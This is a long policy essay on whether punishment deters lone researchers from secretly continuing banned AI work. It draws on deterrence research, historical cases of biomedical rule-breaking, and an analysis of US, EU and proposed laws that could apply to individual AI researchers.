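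The company could offer half the teams a reward for reporting and compare them with the rest. An outside evaluator would have to run the test and keep names from managers, because otherwise staff who feared retaliation would be unlikely to admit noticing something and not reporting it. If OpenAI and several other companies repeated the test every year, a fall in reporting at one company after a controversial dismissal would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than either side has offered so far.

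This would not show how friends and relatives behave, but the forty volunteers who secretly do harmless research to test detection could help measure that. At the end, each would list the people they had told, and the evaluator would check how many had contacted an authority. If each volunteer told three people, there would be 120 confidants, enough to tell a reporting rate of 5% from one of 20%. The evaluator would have to explain the test to the confidants soon afterwards, since some would have spent months worrying about whether to turn in a friend.

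## Whether punishment deters: researchers who broke the rules before

A tip or a chip-sale record can lead investigators to one person. Whether finding that person discourages others depends on what they think would happen to them if they did the same.

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person compares what they hope to gain by breaking a rule with what they expect it to cost:

expected cost = chance of being caught × penalty

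The penalty includes everything the person would suffer if caught, such as time in prison, lost earnings and the loss of friends' respect. If the expected penalty is smaller than the gain, the person breaks the rule.

The engineer with sixteen H100s can finish a project in six months. At the detection rate of 5% a year assumed earlier, the chance of being caught in that time is about 2.5%. If being caught were equivalent to losing $10 million, the expected loss would be $250,000, so an engineer who hoped to sell the result for $1 million would go ahead. A government could cancel out that gain by raising either the chance of being caught during the project to 10% or the penalty to $40 million.

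In the formula, raising the penalty works as well as raising the chance of being caught. But penalties are limited because a person has only one career and one lifetime to lose, while the chance of being caught could in principle rise to 100%.

### What studies of crime have found

*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In it, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, summarised for policymakers the American criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the evidence, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*.

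Nagin, in the later chapter *Deterrence*, singles out five studies of prison that he finds convincing. In one, a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, many more paid when they faced a short but almost certain spell in jail. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one such conviction, but Nagin thinks the cost of those long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

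The other three studies found no clear effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, did not seem to reduce it. Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes once they turned 18 and faced the adult courts. In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but showed no convincing sign of committing fewer crimes. Nagin concludes that making an already long sentence longer achieves little, possibly nothing.

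Part of the explanation may be that someone can lose their job and friends just for being arrested, however short the sentence. Suppose that $3 million of the engineer's $10 million penalty comes from the sentence and $7 million from everything else. Doubling the sentence raises the expected penalty from $250,000 to $325,000, while doubling the chance of being caught raises it to $500,000.

A penalty also can't deter people who haven't heard of it, and NIJ notes that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Seeing a police officer is more likely to influence them than a new law. A review published by the research company NSI (2024) also ranks the certainty of punishment first, then speed, then severity. Nagin is less sure that speed matters, since some people would rather get a prison sentence over with.

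An agency that quietly searched chip-sale records might therefore catch some lone researchers without deterring anyone else. Writing to everyone who buys data-centre chips to ask what the chips are for would cost little and would show buyers that someone was watching.

### People who act from conviction or want fame

Most of these studies concern theft, violence and unpaid fines. Researchers usually have more to lose than the people studied, so losing a career should frighten them more. But a researcher who thinks a discovery will save thousands of lives may value it so highly that no realistic penalty outweighs it.

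Hope can distort the calculation too. The law professor Henry Greely says in Science's *A fatal reaction* (2026) that it is easy to be "blinded by hope", whether for a child, for research or for a company. A researcher blinded this way may judge the risk of arrest correctly but still greatly overestimate what the work will achieve.

Even a person who doesn't mind prison usually wants to finish the work, so a high chance of being stopped early would still matter to them. Likely discovery afterwards would not deter someone who wants fame, as with He Jiankui, who always planned to announce the gene-edited babies himself. Threatening to withhold the credit or the profit would work better on such a person.

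In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, broke an early rule on genetic engineering when he copied the rat gene for insulin in bacteria. The plasmid he used, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, had provisional approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) but was not yet certified. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, accepts that Ullrich at first misunderstood the rule. Several groups were racing to copy the gene, and Ullrich had heard about the approval by telephone.

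Ullrich destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. His laboratory's leaders announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for Science revealed in September. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

The university later fought the drug company Eli Lilly over a patent on the work, and Lilly, which had money at stake, uncovered facts that two official inquiries had missed. In 1995 a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly broken the rules by continuing to use the plasmid after they learned it was uncertified. The judge also ruled the patent unenforceable because of how the university had described the work, but an appeals court reversed that ruling.

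Governments could take the same approach to AI by forbidding companies to use or pay for methods developed in breach of a ban. This would reduce the profit from secret work, but it would do little to reduce the admiration researchers might get from people who oppose the ban.

### Martin Cline's treatments abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. In May 1979 he asked the university's ethics board for permission. He resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. Four consultants eventually read the plan, and all judged it premature.

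In July 1980, before UCLA's board had decided on his plan, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, in which the body makes too little normal haemoglobin. He used recombinant DNA after promising the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not. The board rejected his plan the day after he finished in Italy.

Cline's colleagues talked, as He Jiankui's did, but in Cline's case the authorities heard. Rumours spread among blood specialists, and an NIH scientist passed them on to John Fletcher, the bioethicist at the NIH's hospital. Fletcher telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. In September the head of the NIH office that oversaw research on people wrote to UCLA's chancellor, and in October the Los Angeles Times published the story. The NIH could act on a rumour because it had an office for such cases and paid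 for much of Cline's research. A person who heard rumours about the engineer's project would have no equivalent office to tell today.

UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division while it investigated, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). He resigned from the post. The investigations, which ended in May 1981, found that he had broken the rules on human subjects and on recombinant DNA. The NIH ended several of his grants early and, for three years, required him to attach its report to any application for NIH money or for permission to do similar research.

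He stayed at UCLA and continued to publish, including a review of the genetics of leukaemia in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1994. Both patients survived for more than a decade thanks to other treatments.

The penalty was real but did not end his career. It may have deterred others, but in the following years the NIH also set up a national review for gene therapy, and it had considered 149 proposals by the end of 1996. Other researchers now had both the warning of his punishment and a lawful way to try gene therapy, and it is unclear which did more to keep them within the rules.

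### William Halford's vaccine

William Halford, a researcher at Southern Illinois University (SIU), was developing a herpes vaccine from a live but weakened virus. He had a doctorate but was not a physician. In 2011 he learned that he had a rare nasal cancer, and he later wrote that he was unlikely to live long enough to test the vaccine "by the traditional route".

He injected himself more than two dozen times and also injected three members of his family. Between 2011 and 2014 he apparently also injected at least 15 other people, some of them in hotel rooms in Springfield, Illinois, according to Illinois Times. In 2016 Rational Vaccines, a company he had co-founded, ran a trial with 17 patients on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. No ethics board oversaw any of this, and the government of St Kitts said it had not known about the trial.

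SIU School of Medicine's *Statement in Response to Rational Vaccines' Clinical Trial* (2018) acknowledges that the university heard about the Caribbean trial in October 2016, after it had ended. Halford died in June 2017. KFF Health News' *University Was Tipped Off To Possible Unauthorized Trials Of Herpes Vaccine* later revealed that the university received a tip about possible illegal experiments in summer 2017 but did not make it public for months. The organisation, then called Kaiser Health News, had already exposed the injections.

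The university's ethics board then found "serious noncompliance" with university rules and federal regulations. The medical school stopped all its herpes research and opened a misconduct inquiry, according to KFF Health News' *University Under Fire For Off-The-Grid Herpes Vaccine Experiments*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a criminal investigation, which was unusual because it normally deals with research violations by barring people from future trials. KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* quotes a former FDA lawyer who expected the investigation to deter others.

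The case led to no charges. The FDA had the university suspend its own inquiry and had not let it resume by late 2022. In September 2022, a federal office told the university it would face no sanctions. The university's lawyer had argued that Halford hid his work so well it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to prevent another such case. Three participants who said the vaccine had harmed them sued the company, which contested the claims.

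Rational Vaccines continued to develop the vaccine. It had raised $42 million by then and was planning new trials in Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Its chief executive blamed the early violations on Halford.

No penalty could have deterred Halford much, because he did not expect to live long enough to suffer it. But he cared about the vaccine, so he would have had a strong reason to follow the rules if regulators had been certain to refuse any product that began with secret injections. If the vaccine worked, however, that policy would also keep it from patients. The dilemma would be worse in AI if a secret project discovered a way to make models safer.

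### Zilong Qiu and the girl in Shanghai

Zilong Qiu, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, led the gene-editing trial in which a six-year-old girl died in March 2025. Her parents had approached him in 2023 because she had a rare genetic disorder that slows development. Unlike Cline and Halford, Qiu had permission. Xinhua Hospital approved the treatment that January, and Chinese rules did not require approval from the national regulator.

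Two days after the girl died, the hospital's ethics committee concluded that the treatment had caused her death. McCarthy reports in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags in booming Chinese industry* that a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600 in September, and that the hospital ordered "verbal counseling" for the doctor who ran the trial. The girl's parents had paid about 240 times the amount of the fine towards the treatment.

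Qiu's paper appeared in Nature in February 2026 without mentioning the girl's death. Her parents then asked the university for an investigation and a retraction, but it did nothing. They also wrote to the journal, which replied that the university should deal with the ethical issues, according to Live Science's *6-year-old in China dies after experimental treatment, investigation finds*.

On 23 July, Science and the news site Retraction Watch published the story (Borrell, *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*). Retraction Watch reported in a follow-up that, within about a week, the university had opened an investigation and Nature had attached a warning to the paper.

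On 13 November a city work group announced that Qiu and a colleague had been fired. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that neither may take part in government science projects for five years. Both were also listed in a database of serious research dishonesty. Other staff were demoted or warned.

The main offence was concealment. Giving the treatment was not an offence in itself, because the hospital had allowed it. The work group also found that Qiu's team had not promptly given the hospital's lead doctor the results of safety tests in monkeys. The team had accepted money and valuables worth about 1.06 million yuan (roughly $150,000) from the family, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Inquiry Dismisses Two Researchers After Child Dies Following Gene Therapy* (2026). The work group found no fabricated data.

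It is too early to know whether Qiu will return to research. The five-year ban covers government projects, but he has a gene-therapy company, so he might still have access to private money.

The hospital knew within days of the girl's death that the treatment had killed her, yet the researchers kept their jobs for another 19 months. Institutions may prefer to deal with a scandal quietly because they share the blame. Nagin's findings about the certainty of being caught probably apply only if the people who find out have a reason to act.

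### Comparing the cases

The table gives the time from the first known breach until the public heard about it. For Qiu, it starts with the girl's death.

| Case | How the public found out | Time taken | Penalty | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich, 1977 | A reporter | About 8 months | None, but a long patent dispute for the university | Never had to stop |
| Cline, 1980 | A newspaper, after rumours among colleagues | 3 months | Lost his post as division head and several grants | Stayed at UCLA |
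| Halford, 2011–16 | Journalists, after his death | About 6 years | None | Died first, but his company carried on |
| Qiu, 2025 | Journalists, after the parents came forward | 16 months | Lost his job, with a five-year ban from government projects | Too early to know |

Journalists made all four cases public, as they did He Jiankui's. In Halford's and Qiu's cases, they relied heavily on patients or their families. An AI experiment has no patients, so a reporter would have to depend on colleagues, friends or records.

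The penalties varied too much for another researcher to predict what they would face. A scientist who knew about Halford could reasonably have concluded that treating people abroad carried little risk of punishment, while one who knew about He Jiankui would have expected prison. People may just remember the case that suits them, rather than respond to the average penalty as the simple model assumes.

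### How much misconduct goes unpunished

Surveys give some idea of how many scientists break the rules without being caught. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys of scientists about misconduct. About 2% admitted fabricating, falsifying or altering data at least once, and about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had falsified data. Several people may know about the same offender, so the 14% figure is not an estimate of how many scientists falsify data. Fanelli considers the results conservative because people are reluctant to confess.

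Very few researchers who falsify data ever face a federal penalty. The US Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service funds, mostly through the NIH. In recent years it has usually announced about a dozen findings of misconduct a year, or fewer. The NIH says it supports more than 300,000 researchers. If 2% of them falsify data once in a thirty-year career, that is about 200 offences a year, and a dozen findings would cover only about 6% of them.

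This figure is very rough because universities punish some people without a federal finding, and many offenders probably falsify data more than once. But it suggests that a scientist thinking of inventing a result has little reason to fear the federal government.

A finding doesn't always end a career either. In *Life After Research Misconduct* (2017), Kyle Galbraith tracked 284 researchers the office had sanctioned between 1992 and 2016. Nearly half kept publishing, and a small group later won more than $100 million in NIH grants between them. If the chance of a finding is 6% and half of those sanctioned leave research, an offender has about a 3% chance of losing their career this way.

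These numbers concern fraud, which is different from defying a ban. A scientist who invents data wants others to believe it, so the evidence is in a published paper that anyone can check. Someone who secretly develops an AI method may never publish anything, so the chance of catching them could be lower still.

### The people missing from the record

The known cases don't include offenders who were never caught, which makes it as hard to judge a penalty's effect as to estimate a detection rate. They also don't include anyone who considered breaking the rules and decided against it, and these are the people a deterrent affects.

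Suppose a severe penalty deters 990 of the 1,000 researchers tempted to break the rules, and the authorities catch four of the ten who go ahead. In another country, where 1,000 researchers are also tempted, a weak penalty deters nobody, and the authorities catch four of the 1,000 offenders. Both countries have four known cases, although the severe penalty prevented 990 offences and the weak one prevented none.

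It is also hard to tell whether He Jiankui's prison sentence deterred other researchers. McCarthy describes him as the only researcher known to have engineered human embryos for implantation. Fear of punishment may have stopped others, but doctors also have few medical reasons to edit embryos, most scientists disapprove of it, and someone may have done it secretly.

The careers of known offenders are slightly more informative, because they show whether punishment stops the same person from reoffending. Nagin and two colleagues reviewed the research and found that prison, compared with penalties such as probation, either made no difference to reoffending or slightly increased it, though they did not consider the evidence firm enough to guide policy. Taking away a lone AI researcher's chips might therefore do more to prevent a second offence than a longer sentence would.

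### What data would show deterrence

A good test would count offences whether or not anyone punished them, and compare people who faced different risks of punishment. Research on duplicate publication, or publishing the same work twice, comes close to meeting the first condition. Harold Garner used software to compare abstracts across the biomedical literature, which could reveal duplicates that no editor had noticed. Pimple reports in *How common is bad behavior in science?* that the number of duplicates stopped rising after 2003 and fell sharply between 2006 and 2008.

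Garner thought that people who would once have broken the rules were no longer doing so. Authors may well have realised that software could now catch them, but they may also have learned to reword their abstracts. There was no comparison group of authors whose work went unchecked.

An AI company could run an experiment on a minor rule, such as a requirement to label every computing job with an approved project. It could tell a random half of 2,000 researchers that it would check one job in twenty, and the other half that it would check one in two. Afterwards it would examine everyone's logs. If 40 people in the first group had broken the rule and 20 in the second, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The company could also vary the penalty within each group, from a warning to a month without access to the cluster, and see whether that affected how many people broke the rule.

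Governments would also need evidence from people who oppose a real ban, because people who forget a label don't do it out of conviction. They could use an anonymous survey that protects anyone who confesses. Each researcher tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and says truthfully whether they have done forbidden research if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession or came from the coin. If 53% of the answers are "yes", the coin accounts for 50 percentage points. The other three come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 6% of researchers have broken the ban.

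The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 answers, the true figure could be from almost zero to about 12%, and narrowing that range to 4% to 8% would take around 10,000 answers. Some people would still lie, but if they lied about as often each time, a repeated survey could show whether violations were falling.

Countries could then introduce tougher enforcement at different times and compare the results. If violations fell where officials had started contacting chip buyers but not where courts had only lengthened sentences, that would suggest Nagin's conclusion also applies to people who think the ban is wrong.

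## What the law can charge an individual AI researcher with

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union do not make it a crime for a researcher to continue AI work that their employer has stopped. Prosecutors would have to find an older law that the researcher had broken along the way, as they did with Zhu and his COVID tests. Whether they found one would depend mostly on whether the researcher had taken files, accessed computers without permission or lied to somebody, and hardly at all on how dangerous the work was.

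### Whom the AI laws bind

California's SB 53 applies only to "frontier developers", those whose models pass its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though the National Law Review notes that "any person" can be one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an almost identical definition and adds that a "person" can be "an individual". The New York law can therefore cover individuals, but only those with enough compute, and the engineer with sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to reach the threshold.

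Under the RAISE Act, an engineer who further trains a published model at home could have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. The Act counts the compute of a model's original training together with any later training, so if a company published the weights of a model just above the threshold, the engineer's version would also be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must also be someone who has "used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the engineer does not meet that requirement.

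Even a private person who crossed the threshold would face little risk of a fine, because the fines in both states apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York originally defined large developers by their compute, but an amendment replaced this test with the one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A secretive project with a rich backer and no customers, which might have met the old test, cannot meet the new one. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

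Neither state forbids any research. Their laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a large company can also be liable for breaking its own plan. If a company promises in its plan to halt a certain kind of training and an employee secretly continues it, the state might be able to fine the company, but it could not fine the employee.

The EU's AI Act can also apply to individuals. It defines a provider as "a natural or legal person", or a public body, that develops an AI system or general-purpose model and places it on the market. But the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market, as well as models developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on other users. A researcher who keeps the work private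 therefore falls outside the Act.

Publishing a model could change that. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The engineer's chips could perform that much computation in six months. Someone who released such a model in the course of business, even for free, would become a provider and could face a fine. A hobbyist might still be exempt.

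### Older laws that reach individuals

Several older American laws apply to anyone, whatever their revenue or how many chips they have. The table simplifies what someone would have to prove in court.

| Law | What the prosecutor or claimant must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret theft | The owner protected valuable secret information, and the defendant knowingly took it for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years in prison |
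| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Federal computer misuse | The defendant deliberately got information from a computer, or a part of one, that was off limits | Usually 1 to 5 years for a first offence |
| Export control | The defendant shared something that needed a licence, had none, and knew that this was unlawful | 20 years |
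| Breach of contract | The defendant broke a valid agreement and caused a loss | Damages or a court order |
| Negligence | The defendant owed others a duty of care, was careless, and caused harm | Damages |

An employee who secretly continues the work on the company's machines can probably be charged with computer misuse under federal law only if the files or systems they use are off limits to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he used for his job. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the law, which forbids entering files or systems that are off limits but does not cover using legitimate access for a bad purpose. An employee whose account still opens the closed project's files is in much the same position. If the employer had revoked that access and the employee got in with a colleague's password,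 prosecutors would have a case. Closing accounts on the day of a shutdown is therefore useful even against someone skilled enough to get back in, because doing so would then be a crime as well as a breach of company rules.

California has a broader law against using computer services without permission. It exempts employees acting outside their jobs if they cause no injury or use no more than $250 worth of services. At $2.50 per chip-hour, sixteen H100s would reach the $250 limit in just over six hours. Someone who ran jobs only on idle chips could still claim the exemption by arguing that they had injured nobody.

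Trade secret law is a poor fit for this employee's case because the secrets never leave the company. The employer could fire the employee and sue for breach of contract, but its loss might be only the cost of using the chips, about $90,000 for sixteen chips over three months.

### The engineer who took files

Someone who leaves with the employer's documents faces much greater legal risk. The best guide is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China, and he told potential backers he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He copied the files to his own computer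 in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that one of Ding's lawyers told the jury "you can be a bad employee" and "That is not a crime". She was right about the law, but in January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding's links were to technology companies, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese state. The judge called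 the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The maximum sentence for stealing trade secrets is a poor guide to what an engineer can expect. Each theft count against Ding carried up to ten years, but on 1 September he was sentenced to one year in prison less a day. He must also spend two years under supervision after his release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received 46 months for a single count of the same crime, according to the Department of Justice, though his files concerned missile-detection technology.

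An engineer who copied the code of a closed project would be in a position like Ding's, but one who took only what they remembered would be much harder to convict. Memorized information can still be a trade secret, but courts distinguish an employer's secrets from the general skill employees gain on the job, and a method the engineer invents after leaving is not the employer's secret. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant intended someone to benefit economically, which is easy if the defendant is seeking investors but harder if they work out of conviction and sell nothing.

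A more basic limitation is that trade secret law protects the owner's business. If the company had published the dangerous method before stopping the project, anyone could legally continue the work. The same law could punish an engineer who took harmless but valuable code.

A researcher who lies to a supplier could also be charged with fraud. If a ban led cloud companies to ask customers what they were using computing time for, a false answer might be easier to prosecute than the research itself. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to win a contract can be guilty of fraud even without intending to cost the other side money. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that computing time counts as property.

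### Changing employers and sharing knowledge

A researcher who moves to a rival company after a shutdown often breaks no law. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that forbid former employees to compete, so the old employer can protect its secrets but cannot stop the researcher from working on the same problem. If a company voluntarily stops a project for safety reasons, a competitor may hire the whole team.

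Export controls can restrict what a person tells others, even within the country. Scher and colleagues cite the American rule on "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. An engineer in San Francisco may need a licence to explain the design of a restricted chip to a Chinese colleague there.

That rule covers much less AI research than it might seem. The controls concentrate on chips and chipmaking equipment. Ordinary training methods are mostly uncontrolled, and published information is generally exempt. In November, the government also dropped its control on exporting model weights. An engineer could therefore probably teach a foreign friend a new training method today without committing an export offence, unless it was for a military purpose or the friend was subject to sanctions.

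People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, but only after the harm has occurred. They would have to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their injury, which could be difficult if a stranger had downloaded and misused the model. A New York bill, A8833, would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries, according to LegiPlex, so claimants would not have to prove carelessness. Neither rule helps much against an individual whose savings would cover only a tiny part of the damage.

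### Proposals for new crimes

The most direct proposal for dealing with lone researchers is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

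The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish any person or organisation that "attempts to violate or circumvent" its ban or pause. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals, which it compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Unlike SB 53, the proposal has no minimum revenue, so it would apply to someone working alone at home.

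The definitions would determine what such a person could legally do. MeriTalk describes the forbidden systems as ones that surpass human intelligence and can overthrow human government. Nobody can build one on sixteen chips with today's methods, though an attempt would also be an offence. The pause on "advanced AI development" would matter more to the engineer, and could cover almost anything from a frontier training run to a new way of training a small model.

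A Tennessee bill shows how a bad definition can make an offence far too broad. As introduced in December 2025, SB1493 would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI to do certain things, including encouraging suicide, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1493* (2025). Class A felonies in Tennessee carry 15 to 60 years in prison. But the list also included training an AI to "simulate a human being", and the National Law Review objected that this describes practically every major chatbot. Legislators passed a bill under that number in April 2026, though amendments may have changed the offence considerably.

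Sanders's proposal would forbid a result that a researcher may never reach, while the Tennessee bill would have forbidden something that AI developers do every day. A law aimed at dangerous research needs to cover the work done before a dangerous system exists, without also covering ordinary computer science.

### A student who makes training cheaper

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems".

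Suppose a master's student is building a small language model to summarise medical records. She changes how the training algorithm corrects the model's errors and finds that training takes 20% less compute. She plans to put the result in her thesis and publish the code.

Her project might qualify for the draft's exemption for research on particular uses, but that depends on whether the research advances general abilities. Her method would work equally well for a model that writes software, so her good intentions and medical data would not be enough to exempt the project.

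It is also doubtful whether a 20% saving is "dramatic", since it is modest on its own. But if ten students each found an independent 20% saving, together they would reduce the compute needed by about 89%, because 0.8¹⁰ is roughly 0.11. Scher and colleagues fear this steady accumulation of results. A court that considered each thesis separately might acquit all ten students, but setting the threshold at 10%, for example, would make ordinary coursework a crime.

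The student cannot be sure how much her method saves. It might save little on her machine and far more in a data centre, like the design in Davidson's example that looks minor in small runs. She might learn this only when a large company tried her code, which would already be public by then.

Most people would think it wrong to send the researcher to prison, and criminal law usually wouldn't allow it, because serious crimes normally require a guilty state of mind. The draft's definition doesn't mention what the researcher knew or intended. A national law could fill this gap by punishing only people who knew that officials had forbidden the work. Before publishing, she could ask the office that the draft would set up for researchers' questions. If the office told her to stop and she published anyway, the case against her would be much stronger. Her supervisor could also be liable.

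### Free speech and secret knowledge

In the United States, a law that stopped the student from publishing would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech.

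An appeals panel agreed with Bernstein in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that decision to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. A year later, a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program to unlock copy-protected DVDs.

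These rulings suggest that the government could restrict training more easily than publishing. Running a program on sixteen chips looks more like an activity than like speech, and legislators routinely regulate dangerous activities. A paper explaining the method is speech in the ordinary sense. The weights of a trained model are harder to classify, because people can publish them like a text but can't read them, and their main purpose is to make a computer do something.

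Supporters of a ban can point to a much stricter precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all data on "the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" secret by default. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Officials decide what people may publish. A similar law on AI could make a better training method secret as soon as an engineer discovered it at home.

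The doctrine has had one major test in court. In March 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive*, a political magazine, not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources, interviews and visits to factories. The judge thought the danger of nuclear war outweighed the harm of a delay. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

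The government could argue that this case shows judges will restrict speech when the possible harm is grave enough. If a short paper could let thousands of people build something uncontrollable, waiting until one of them did so would defeat the purpose of the law. The Supreme Court also accepted limits on teaching in 2010, when it upheld a law that forbids Americans from training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations.

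Opponents of a ban on publishing have at least as good a case. The law of 2010 concerns help for particular groups, while a ban would keep information from everyone. Nuclear secrets were also unusually easy to recognise because a bomb design has few innocent uses, whereas the same training method can serve both a hospital and a weapons laboratory. Nobody doubted in 1979 that hydrogen bombs work, but experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe. A judge would probably want strong evidence about the particular method, and the government could hardly present that evidence in public without revealing the method.

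In the *Progressive* case, a court order stopped one magazine from publishing but could not stop other people from working out the same facts. Many AI researchers pursue similar ideas, so a secrecy order might delay a method by only a few months.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 would also be of little use against a lone researcher. It lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use what they describe in a patent application, and Scher and colleagues note that officials have issued hundreds of such orders about cryptography. But a researcher could avoid an order by not applying for a patent.

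### Moving abroad

An engineer who faced 20 years in prison in the United States might move to a country that still allowed the research. That country would usually have no legal basis for extraditing the engineer, because most extradition treaties require the act to be a crime in both countries.

The United States can apply its laws to citizens abroad. Americans already need permission from the Department of Energy to help many foreign nuclear programmes, even if they contribute only knowledge. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would forbid Americans from advancing AI in China. Such a law could deter people from leaving if they hope to return to the United States, but it would not affect a foreign engineer who had worked in California and then gone home.

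Sanctions are another option and do not require a trial. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions typically freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with the target, so they could cut off an engineer abroad from American cloud companies and investors. They would do little against someone who has savings in another currency and already has sixteen chips.

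Remote work makes it hard to say where a crime took place. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires a person in a second to operate chips in a third. Their draft agreement makes each country responsible for its own part, including hosting the chips and funding the work. That would be effective among signatories, but a single country outside the agreement could offer that person a home, a data centre and an employer.

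### What a statute or ruling would have to settle

A legislature would first have to choose an act a jury can recognise. China's 2021 law on gene-edited babies, for example, makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The nearest equivalent in AI might be training a model with more than a certain amount of compute. But half of the methods Barnett studied used so little compute that any limit low enough to cover them would also cover students' work.

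For lone researchers, it may be better to make it a crime to continue after receiving an official order to stop. The prosecutor would have to prove only that the researcher received the order and carried on, so a jury would not have to decide how dangerous a training method was. The researcher would get a clear warning and could appeal to a judge. But officials cannot send an order to someone they have not found, so a person working in secret could publish one discovery without committing a crime. Legislators could add a second offence for people who deliberately hide work they know is illegal, with a higher standard of proof for that knowledge.

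Legislators would also have to decide how easily people should be able to tell, before they begin, whether the law covers their work. SB 53 already requires California's officials to consider, when they review its definitions each year, whether a person can tell before training a model that the law will apply, according to the text on Counsel Stack. This clarity matters far more when the penalty is prison, because American courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand.

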